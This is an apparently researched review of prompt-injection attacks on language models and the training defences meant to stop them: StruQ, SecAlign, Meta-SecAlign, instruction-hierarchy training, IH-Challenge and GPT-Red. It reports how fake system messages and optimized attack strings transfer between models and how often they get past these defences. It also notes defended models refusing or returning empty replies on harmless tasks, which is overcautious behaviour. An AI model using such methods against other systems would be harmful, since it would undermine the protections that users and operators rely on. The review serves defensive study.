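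We can't infer from the 16% how Gemini 3 Pro would have done against people who could adapt to its replies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, on which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases and 100 attempts succeeded in 63%. Success rates against competitors, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were as high as 92%, presumably also after 100 attempts.

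Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the Meta-SecAlign-8B that Wen and colleagues tested, was the only model in the competition built mainly to resist injections. The replay included at most nine successful attacks per scenario against each model. It included 217 against Meta-SecAlign-70B, so people beat that model in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that did not require image processing. It included 253 against DeepSeek V3.1, which also can't process images. Because of the limit, these counts show how widely a model failed rather than how often. They still indicate that Meta's specialized training gave much less protection against human attackers than Anthropic's training gave Opus 4.5.

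### Attacks on operators' rules

All these attacks were indirect injections, planted in material the agent read. There is older evidence on people who attack an operator's rule as users. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), an online game, players wrote prompts telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Other players tried to get in without seeing the code or the prompt, and the game judged success by a simple text comparison. Many of the attacks also worked on other models, so human-written attacks on rules in a prompt were already transferring in 2023, before OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy.

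An earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, tested such rules in more realistic settings. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models by almost 2,000 people, with more than 62,000 successes. Many scenarios put explicit rules in the system prompt. For example, a medical assistant had orders never to show a user another patient's records, and a sales agent had to respect a legal limit on the price of insulin. Participants could attack as the user or plant text in outside data, depending on the scenario:

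| Goal | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

(The direct total also includes scenarios in which the agent had to adopt a harmful objective. These rates appear to be per session, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts would be only 3.4%.)

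Indirect injections succeeded several times as often as direct ones for every kind of goal. Models in early 2025 may have learned to follow an operator's rule when a user tried to override it, but not to distrust text from a tool. However, the scenarios were not matched, so the direct ones may have been harder. Many direct attacks also asked for things that models' safety training leads them to refuse even without an operator's rule.

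Zou, Lin and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark, called Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. The results for models that had been in the competition include attacks developed on those same models, but the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in it. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

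This is the best evidence so far that text written to override an operator's rules can transfer to closed models, although the published transfer rates combine direct and indirect attacks. It covers human-written text and models from early 2025.

Text made to look like a new system message was among the most common approaches, and variants of it worked on every model and in every scenario. A model that has learned the instruction hierarchy well should treat such text as coming from its actual sender. The success of this approach suggests that these models often judged a message's authority by its appearance. Like Hofer and colleagues' experiment, this one did not test any model both with and without hierarchy training.

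### Later rounds and newer models

Claude models eventually resisted the ART attacks so well that Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in 2026, uses attacks from a later round of the indirect-injection competition instead. According to Anthropic, this round had 28 new scenarios, and the benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models. The table gives the chance that at least one attack works within one or fifteen attempts:

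| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | | 43.9% |

Anthropic treats its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable because people had attacked that model in the competition. Attacks on the models in the table therefore seem to have succeeded through transfer alone. The attacks were selected for transferability, which raises the success rates, so the rates apply to proven attacks rather than to any attack someone might write.

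RL-Hammer and PISmith never succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, even when trained against them. Human-written attacks from the competition, used unchanged, succeeded within fifteen attempts 43.9% of the time on Luna and 30.4% of the time on Terra. The tasks were different, but the failure of an automated attack is poor evidence that a model resists transferred text.

The ranking of companies warrants some caution because Anthropic ran the comparison and, along with other developers, helped build the benchmark. Training on related attacks may also have improved the results. Dziemian writes that after the first competition, the labs received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models so they could train defenses. OpenAI also used the competition's scenarios in its work on GPT-Red. Differences in safeguards, if anything, should have favored Anthropic's competitors, because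 Anthropic tested Claude without additional protections but tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may include such protections.

Claude did less well against an automated attacker that could keep trying. Shade, a Gray Swan tool, learned to attack 40 coding scenarios on earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it on the new ones with 200 attempts per scenario. On Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.8 were 7.03% and 23 scenarios. Filters that inspect tool results for injections reduced Opus 5's total from 13 scenarios to four. Opus 5.5, its successor, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), although the company found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

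Google has published less. Google DeepMind (2025) described fine-tuning Gemini on automatically generated injections and reported a lower attack success rate, but VentureBeat's later comparison of safety documents lists no injection evaluation for the Gemini 3 models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports a rate below 1% for recent Gemini models. This suggests considerable progress since Gemini 3 Pro's 16%, if the two sets of attacks, both fixed in advance, were about equally strong.

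## Open-weight models trained to ignore injected instructions

Researchers can train a copy of an open-weight model to ignore instructions in untrusted text and then attack both versions, a comparison outsiders can't make with closed models. Teams led by Sizhe Chen, of UC Berkeley and Meta, have built three defenses of this kind, called StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign.

All three made fixed attack texts nearly useless, but strings optimized on the trained models often still worked. There is much less evidence about strings developed on one model and tried on a different, defended model.

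The defenses also cover only part of the instruction hierarchy. They separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, which roughly matches the distinction between a user's message and a tool's output. They don't train a model to rank an operator above a user, so their results apply only to indirect injections.

### How the training works

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the model separate fields for the instruction and the data. Software marks the fields with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data field.

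The model then has to learn what the fields mean. StruQ's training set starts from ordinary examples, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. If an example asks for a summary of an email, StruQ might add a request for a pancake recipe to the email and keep the summary as the correct answer. Half of the examples stay unchanged to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In some of the altered ones, a fake answer comes before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished the first task. The added instructions are as harmless as the real ones, so the model can only tell them apart by where they appear.

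This training makes the right answer more likely but doesn't directly penalize the wrong one. A language model has so many possible outputs that the pancake recipe can remain fairly likely even as the summary becomes more so. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, addressed this by training on pairs of answers with a standard method called direct preference optimization. For each example, the training minimizes

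L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where

- x is the whole input, including the injected instruction
- y_w is the preferred answer, which responds to the real instruction (the summary)
- y_l is the rejected answer, which responds to the injected one (the recipe)
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y
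- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before the training
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1
- β is a constant, here 0.1, that determines how far the probabilities must shift before the loss becomes small.

At the start the two copies are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training lowers the recipe's log-probability by 20 and leaves the summary's unchanged, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the rejected answers after training was about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

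SecAlign needs no human labeling because the preferred and rejected answers both come from existing examples. The rejected answer is the correct answer to the example that supplied the injected instruction.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) later found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign made a larger model much worse at agent tasks. In the training examples, every injection came at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned an empty reply. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead. It also takes both answers from an earlier version of the model, so that training changes little besides the response to injections.

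### Success rates before and after training

In the main StruQ and SecAlign tests, the attacker tried to make the model print one particular word, which is much easier than making it produce an exact tool call.

StruQ cut the success rate of the strongest fixed attack on Llama-7B from 96% to 0%, and no fixed attack exceeded 2% afterwards on either of the two tested models. Part of this reduction came from the filter that deletes fake markers. In a separate test without the filter, training alone reduced the success rate of the best of six fixed attacks from 41% to 0%. Optimized attacks succeeded more often against StruQ. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama-7B but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral-7B, and GCG still succeeded more than half the time on both models.

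The SecAlign paper compares both defenses on five models. Each figure below is the success rate of the best of three attack methods, in percent:

| Model | Fixed, undefended | Fixed, StruQ | Fixed, SecAlign | Optimized, undefended | Optimized, StruQ | Optimized, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59 | 2 | 0 | 89 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 45 | 8 |
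| Llama-7B | 75 | 0.5 | 0 | 97 | 60 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 4 | 0 | 95 | 41 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 43 | 9 |

Chen and colleagues ran three search methods on the SecAlign models after the defensive training, and the low figures in the last column mean that these methods seldom found a string that worked. The figures don't measure how often a string that already worked on the undefended version would still work after the training.

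For Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues added agent benchmarks. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a given word, fixed attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Follow varied harmless instructions, fixed attacks (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Malicious tool call, fixed attack (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Malicious tool call, fixed attack (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
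| Print a given word, GCG | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| User tasks completed without an attack (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |

SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is very weak evidence of resistance because the model could complete hardly any tasks. Meta-SecAlign's 1.9% is much better evidence, since that model completed more user tasks than the undefended one. This improvement was specific to Meta-SecAlign, and its cause is unclear. In both agent benchmarks, the test software repeated the user's request after the tool output, which helps even an undefended model, but the conclusion was the same without the repetition.

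GPT-5's results on the same tests were very different. It made the malicious tool call in only 0.2% of AgentDojo cases, but on SEP, where the injected instructions are harmless, it followed at least one of six versions of the instruction 52.6% of the time. Some of GPT-5's resistance on AgentDojo may therefore come from judging what an instruction would do rather than ignoring all instructions in tool text. The comparison is loose because GPT-5's public interface may include other defenses and handles untrusted text differently.

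### Strings optimized on the defended models

GCG had a 47.1% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, so the training does not stop an attacker who has the weights. Other researchers soon reported higher success rates against all three defenses.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, attacked two SecAlign models with full access to their weights. In its most successful setting, their new attack succeeded in 72.5% of cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 82.5% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each rate comes from 40 test cases, so the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 12 to 14 points. Even the low end of each range is far above the 8% and 1% reported in the SecAlign paper.

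Ordinary GCG also succeeded more often when they ran it. With strings of the same length as in the original tests, it succeeded 32.5% of the time on the SecAlign version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with the 1% reported in the SecAlign paper. They also found that GCG's gradients gave it almost no advantage over random substitutions, much as Hofer and colleagues found on Qwen3-4B. A low GCG success rate may therefore reflect a weak search more than a robust model.

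*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) tests defenses as a developer would before a release. Its method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses copies of the model saved during its defensive training, which outsiders rarely have. It succeeded in up to 100% of cases against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of cases on the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A variant of Checkpoint-GCG that needed only the weights from before and after the training succeeded in 90% of 20 cases.

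An attacker doesn't necessarily need a model's weights to attack it successfully. AutoInject, which only queries its target, succeeded 21.88% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 0% to 3% for fixed templates. People also successfully attacked this model in most scenarios of Gray Swan's competition.

Other defenses have the same problem. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The Meta-SecAlign paper acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, including those of Nasr and colleagues.

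### What carried over in *Claudini*

*Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that attack methods developed on unrelated models "transfer directly" to Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the best ones succeeded 100% of the time. This is a transfer of methods, but it is easy to misread as showing that strings from ordinary open models defeat the defense every time.

Only the search algorithms carried over to Meta-SecAlign. Panfilov and colleagues had AI coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, write and improve programs that search for attack strings. The agents developed these programs on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, where the task was to force the model to output random tokens. The researchers then ran the finished programs on Meta-SecAlign, with access to its weights, and each program searched for new strings there. They say that the methods require gradients from the target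 model.

An attacker who has Meta-SecAlign's weights can make the model print a given word on all 50 test instructions, using a program that nobody designed for this model or for prompt injection. If the strings themselves had transferred, an attacker who had never used the model could have broken it too, and the training would have offered little protection against transferred attacks.

*Claudini* also shows that the reported strength of a defense depends heavily on the attack used to test it. The best existing method that Panfilov and colleagues tuned for comparison succeeded 82% of the time on the 70B model, compared with 47.1% for GCG in the Meta-SecAlign paper. The test cases and computing budgets differed, but an attacker with the weights could clearly do better than 47.1%. *Claudini* does not test whether the same programs could force an exact tool call.

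### Strings developed on other models

The most direct test of transfer would be to optimize strings on the undefended model and replay them unchanged on the defended version. The published work on all three defenses does not appear to include this test. It would naturally extend the Meta-SecAlign paper, which includes a defended version of Qwen3-4B, the model family and size on which Hofer and colleagues developed their GCG strings.

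The fixed attacks are the nearest substitute, because both versions of the model receive the same text. On Llama-3.3-70B, text that made the undefended model print the given word in 95.7% of cases did so in 0.5% after training. Optimized strings might well become much less effective too, since they usually surround a plain request that the trained model has learned to ignore. This is only a reasonable guess, because a search can also find weaknesses that fixed text doesn't exploit.

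Yang and colleagues ran the closest test with optimized strings. They used Checkpoint-GCG to develop a universal string on the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it succeeded on 75.3% of new requests. They then tried a string from this model, without further optimization, on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta built from the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it succeeded 63.9% of the time. If this was the same string, its success rate on the second model was about 85% of its rate on the first.

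That is also about three times the 20.7% that the Meta-SecAlign paper reports for GCG run directly on the 8B model, although the two groups may have tested different releases. Here a good string from a related model beat a weaker search on the target itself, even though we usually expect an attacker with access to the target to do better.

The result shows that Meta-SecAlign's training fails to block some transferred strings, and the attack is practical because defended models of this kind are publicly available. However, the result comes from one string and one easy goal, and the source and target were closely related models with similar defensive training. It therefore doesn't show that a string optimized on an undefended model would work.

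Yang and colleagues also tested strings optimized on SecAlign versions of Mistral and Qwen models against Meta-SecAlign-8B, and none worked. This supports Hofer and colleagues' conclusion about model families more directly than their own experiment did, because only the source model changed. Strings from ordinary GCG also failed every time, but we learn little from that because ordinary GCG had not found a universal string that worked on the source model either.

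Training the source model to resist injections may help an attacker, because a string that gets past one defended model has already overcome the kind of resistance it will meet on the next. RL-Hammer generally transferred better after training against Meta-SecAlign-8B than against plain Llama alone, and human-written attacks that had beaten the most robust models also transferred best.

For these open models, training to ignore injected instructions blocks almost all fixed text that works on the untrained version, and probably many strings optimized on that version. It gives far less protection against strings optimized on the defended model or on a close relative with similar training. An attacker targeting a closed model usually has no such relative to optimize strings on, so the same kind of training could block more transferred strings there than it did on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

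## OpenAI's IH-Challenge training and the attacks it was tested on

Unlike the open-weight defenses, OpenAI's training also covers users who try to override an operator. Two OpenAI papers, from 2024 and 2026, compare a model with and without this training and report large gains against fixed attacks. Neither includes tests of strings optimized on another company's open model.

### The first hierarchy training, on GPT-3.5 Turbo

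Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, made their training data in two ways. For compatible instructions, they took a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it across messages of different rank. The model was trained to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed.

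If the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an instruction to print a greeting, the correct answer lists the verbs in that instruction. To generate many such answers, the researchers told a model to treat any instructions in the text as data, and discarded the cases where it obeyed them anyway. They then removed this warning from the prompts and trained on the remaining answers, so that the model would learn to treat such instructions as data without being told.

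For indirect injections, OpenAI's researchers assumed that no instruction on a web page was legitimate. They used reinforcement learning to train an attack model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when the instructions confused the original model. The model being trained to resist these attacks had to give the answer it would have given without the planted instructions.

The researchers left jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections in the output of tools other than web browsing out of the training data to test whether the training generalized. They compared the trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version fine-tuned in a similar way but without the hierarchy data, so the difference is probably due to those data. Robustness rose by up to 63% (apparently percentage points) on the main tests and by up to 34% on the attacks left out of training.

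The same attack model wrote the training injections and the tool injections used for testing, so the test injections were new mainly in where they appeared. The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because, according to an appendix, the jailbreaks were placed in the system message, which has the highest rank. Unless that is an error, learning to rank users below the system can't explain the gain.

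Unlike the work on SecAlign, the tool test includes attack text optimized against an undefended model and then tried on a defended one. But the defended model had already been trained on text from the same attacker. The paper includes no tests of gradient-optimized strings, and Wallace, Xiao and colleagues thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### How IH-Challenge works

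IH-Challenge, released in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning throughout. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways such training can go wrong. A model may break a rule because the task is too hard, rather than because it ranked the instructions incorrectly. A language model acting as judge may grade the reply wrongly. The model being trained may also learn to earn a high reward by refusing everything.

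The tasks are therefore very simple. A system or developer message sets a rule, such as including a certain word, using only ASCII characters or keeping a PIN secret, and a short program checks whether the reply follows it. Some tasks combine two to six rules. In others, the model must find a fact in the next message and report it in a strict format, so it has to read hostile text closely without obeying it. A fourth group consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them.

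A language model drafted each task and its grading program, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues discarded the programs that graded these samples incorrectly and reviewed the rest by hand. Each program checks only whether a reply follows the higher-ranked rule, so it remains valid whatever an attacker writes in the lower-ranked message.

During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes that message. It drafts an attack, tries it on the current version of the model being trained (the defender), checks whether the defender broke the rule, and revises the draft within a fixed number of tries. The defender then answers the final version several times, and training reinforces the replies that keep the rule. The attack model is not trained, but its attacks get harder because it revises them against an improving defender. OpenAI's later self-play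 training, which Wallace and colleagues describe in the GPT-Red paper, also trains the attacker.

### GPT-5-Mini before and after

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, where robustness is the share of cases in which the model kept to the higher-ranked instruction. The table shows some of those tests, followed by two separate tests that include injections in tool output:

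| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, system against user | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI conversations, system against user | 84% | 95% |
| OpenAI conversations, developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI conversations, system against developer | 86% | 86% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten conflicts | 82% | 89% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
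| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

The average gain was 10 points, but it was probably much larger on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. The paper reports that the average score on 12 tests with tasks from outside IH-Challenge rose by about 6 points, from 88.9% to 94.8%. Scores on the other four tests, which probably use IH-Challenge's own kinds of task, must have risen by about 22 points on average. Even some of the outside tests resemble the training. Tensor Trust, for example, involves guarding a secret, much like the PIN tasks.

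The lack of improvement on conflicts between system and developer messages is puzzling, because the training should have covered those too, and Guo and colleagues do not explain it. This result matters less for injections than the others, since attackers usually write as users or plant text in tool output.

The training also seems to help against jailbreaks when the system prompt contains a safety policy. In that setting, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness on the same tests.

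The training slightly reduced chat quality. GPT-5-Mini's replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 71% of the time before the training and 66% afterwards, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed.

### The trade-off with needless refusal

The 2024 hierarchy-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo handled most harmless requests about as well as the comparison model, but did worse on innocent questions about its system prompt and on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

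Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off by leaving out the tasks that penalize refusal:

| | All tasks | Without the refusal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness on safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Without those tasks, the model looked slightly more robust and safer but was much less useful, so comparing the two versions only by attack success would favor the worse one. GPT-5-Mini-R, which was trained with all the tasks, handled harmless Tensor Trust requests about as well as GPT-5-Mini (90% against 91%), so refusals are unlikely to account for its gains on that test. Its perfect score on harmless IH-Challenge requests, up from 79%, is less informative because the model had trained on very similar requests.

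### Fixed attacks as transfer tests

To measure generalization, Guo and colleagues also ran their attack model on new tasks against a checkpoint (a saved version of a defender) that they had set aside. They kept the resulting messages as a fixed test set. The checkpoint is the source model for transfer and GPT-5-Mini-R is the target, because the attacker adapted its messages to the checkpoint and got no feedback from GPT-5-Mini-R. The paper does not report how often the messages worked on the checkpoint, so the share of their success that carried over to GPT-5-Mini-R cannot be calculated.

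It does report significant gains against other held-out attacks on the same kinds of task, including text posing as a system message, prompts from a separately trained attack model, and a fixed collection of human attacks. The OpenAI conversations in the table are similar, since they come from people who attacked the company's earlier models. Together, these results are good evidence that hierarchy training makes readable attacks developed on related models less likely to succeed.

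The increase from 44% to 100% was on a different fixed set of injections, meant to cause harmful actions such as sending malicious emails. In the published IH-Challenge examples, the attack is in a user or developer message, so this resistance to injections in tool text seems to have carried over from training on direct conflicts. GPT-5-Mini gained only 3 points on CyberSecEval 2, where it had little room to improve.

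Guo and colleagues do not say which model the injections were developed on, but they compare the injections to an attack that OpenAI had demonstrated on ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an in-house attack model found that attack after training against the company's browser agent. The attack model could see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. If the test set has a similar origin, it measures transfer from one OpenAI model to another, by an attacker with unusually good access to the first.

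An attack string optimized on another company's open model is developed without feedback from any OpenAI model, and GPT-5-Mini already resisted such strings before IH-Challenge training. In the experiment by Hofer and colleagues, GCG strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5-Mini, whereas OpenAI's internal injections succeeded 56% of the time on the same starting model. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on which model it was developed against.

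IH-Challenge therefore can't be why the Qwen strings failed, and they already succeeded so rarely that it could hardly reduce their success rate further. Earlier hierarchy training might still have contributed to their failure, because OpenAI had used it since at least GPT-4o-mini.

### Attackers who could adapt

GPT-5-Mini-R scored 100% on the injection test, but this does not show that it resisted every attack. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and let them revise their messages after each failure. For each combination of model and task type, the attackers who succeeded usually split $510, which gave them a reason to work on the hard cases and keep their methods to themselves.

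| Model | Attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

People broke GPT-5-Mini-R on about a third as many tasks as they did GPT-5-Mini, even though they made more attempts. The training clearly helped against people who could adapt, at least on the kinds of task used in training. The benefit of the monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each reply for violations, is less certain because the drop from 11.7% to 7.1% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The true margins are probably wider, since the roughly 270 tasks per model came from only 19 types.

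Guo and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, which stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually on all three kinds of task they tried. The monitor slowed this rise considerably, although it had done little to help GPT-5-Mini-R against fixed attacks.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tested another defense against fixed and adaptive attacks. The defense has models check their own conversations or draft replies for conflicts between instructions. On GPT-5.3, it reduced rule violations by 86% under fixed attacks but by only 45% under adaptive ones.

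### Independent tests of hierarchy training

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest outside evidence on attacks that a model was not trained on, in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They trained open models to reason about how the system and user messages relate before answering. Their dataset, which contains no safety data, has about 7,200 examples with rules that a program can check. In half of them, Claude rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system message.

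They then tried attacks from Tensor Trust, whose players had written them against GPT-3.5 Turbo. This makes the experiment a transfer test with and without hierarchy training on the same model, a comparison that the studies of GPT-5 and Claude lack. The table gives attack success rates, with the same safety rules and the same reminder about priority in the system prompt both times:

| Model | Before training | After training |
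|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 39.5% | 57.9% |

On Qwen3-8B, training reduced the number of successful injections by about a third. Direct injections can therefore transfer from a closed model to open ones, and hierarchy training can reduce this transfer, though many injections still worked after it. The newest Qwen model in the table was more resistant before this training than the others were after it, so general progress between model generations may matter more than a modest amount of extra training.

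Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, became more vulnerable after training. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between resisting attacks and refusing too much. The model handled only 33.3% of legitimate Tensor Trust requests correctly before training and 71.7% afterwards, so part of its earlier resistance may have been a general failure to follow instructions.

The reasoning step also affected this trade-off. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without it, the success rate of jailbreaks in one collection fell from 41.3% to 27.6%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 97.6% to 77.6%. Guo and colleagues criticize the dataset for its fixed and relatively mild attacks, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that automated attacks still need testing.

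Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, did test an automated attacker. Building on Guo and colleagues' work, they trained Qwen3.6-27B with rewards for ignoring injected instructions. They then trained a separate PISmith attack model against each version. With ten attempts per case, PISmith succeeded 97.9% of the time on the original model and 61.2% on the trained one. The experiment doesn't directly measure IH-Challenge, because it used different data and a language model as judge, but it does show that a model rewarded for resisting injections can still be quite weak against an attacker trained against it.

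Changing the training signal made a much larger difference, reducing PISmith's success rate to 9.0%. SecOPD, the paper's own method, has the model answer a text that contains an injection, then compares each token of the answer with what the original model would probably have written without the injection. This returns to the 2024 idea of answering as if the conflicting instruction did not exist, but gives feedback on each token instead of one score for the whole reply.

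*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) tests a defense against gradient-optimized strings. The defense adds a signal of each instruction's rank at several layers inside the model, instead of relying only on markers in the text. GCG attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often against it than against the next best defense. The strings were optimized on the defended models, so the result measures white-box resistance and doesn't show whether strings optimized on other models would transfer.

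Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, point out that the conflicts in IH-Challenge always involve a constraint, such as a banned word or a required format, and never two competing tasks. Indirect injections often do involve competing tasks, for instance when the user asks the model to summarize an email and the injected text tells it to forward the email.

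Chen and colleagues wrote 9,544 examples to fill the gap. In each one, the system message and the user message both ask the model to transform the text of the other. After training on them, Qwen3.5-9B retained more of its no-conflict performance when instructions conflicted. The share it retained rose by 34.3 points on tests it had not trained for, which included injections in tool results. Gemma4-12B, a Google model that started stronger, gained 19.4 points. In a few cases the models did better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of excessive caution. They tested only fixed attacks and did not add their examples to IH-Challenge, so it is unknown whether GPT-5-Mini-R would benefit.

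## GPT-Red's attacks and the training of GPT-5.6

The attack model in IH-Challenge could revise its messages but did not learn from one task to the next. OpenAI then trained an attacker, GPT-Red, and used its injections to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues, who described GPT-Red in July 2026, call its training the largest documented safety training run, with about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model.

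The paper has some evidence on transfer, nearly all of it between OpenAI's own models. It does not test gradient-optimized strings, which Wallace and colleagues treat as a separate approach with "difficulty transferring to new models or settings".

### The self-play loop

Each round starts with a task, a defender (the model under attack) and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email or a single search result. GPT-Red receives a malicious goal, drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. Only its final submission counts. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider could not control.

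GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack causes a valid failure, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task. Suppose a user asks the defender to summarize an email, and the email tells it to send a password to a stranger. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender sends the password, while the defender earns one if it ignores the instruction and writes the summary. If the defender stops work at the first suspicious sentence, neither earns a reward, which discourages the needless refusals that Guo and colleagues had to train against.

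For direct injections, the tasks extend those of IH-Challenge, and programs check the result.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as RL-Hammer had. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that GPT-Red had to look for each one's weakness. The defenders in the final run were OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5, which was also GPT-Red's starting model.

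Training both the attacker and the defender also mattered for transfer. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did better against the defender it had trained on and worse against others. They give no figures, but RL-Hammer, which also trained only the attacker, had a similar weakness.

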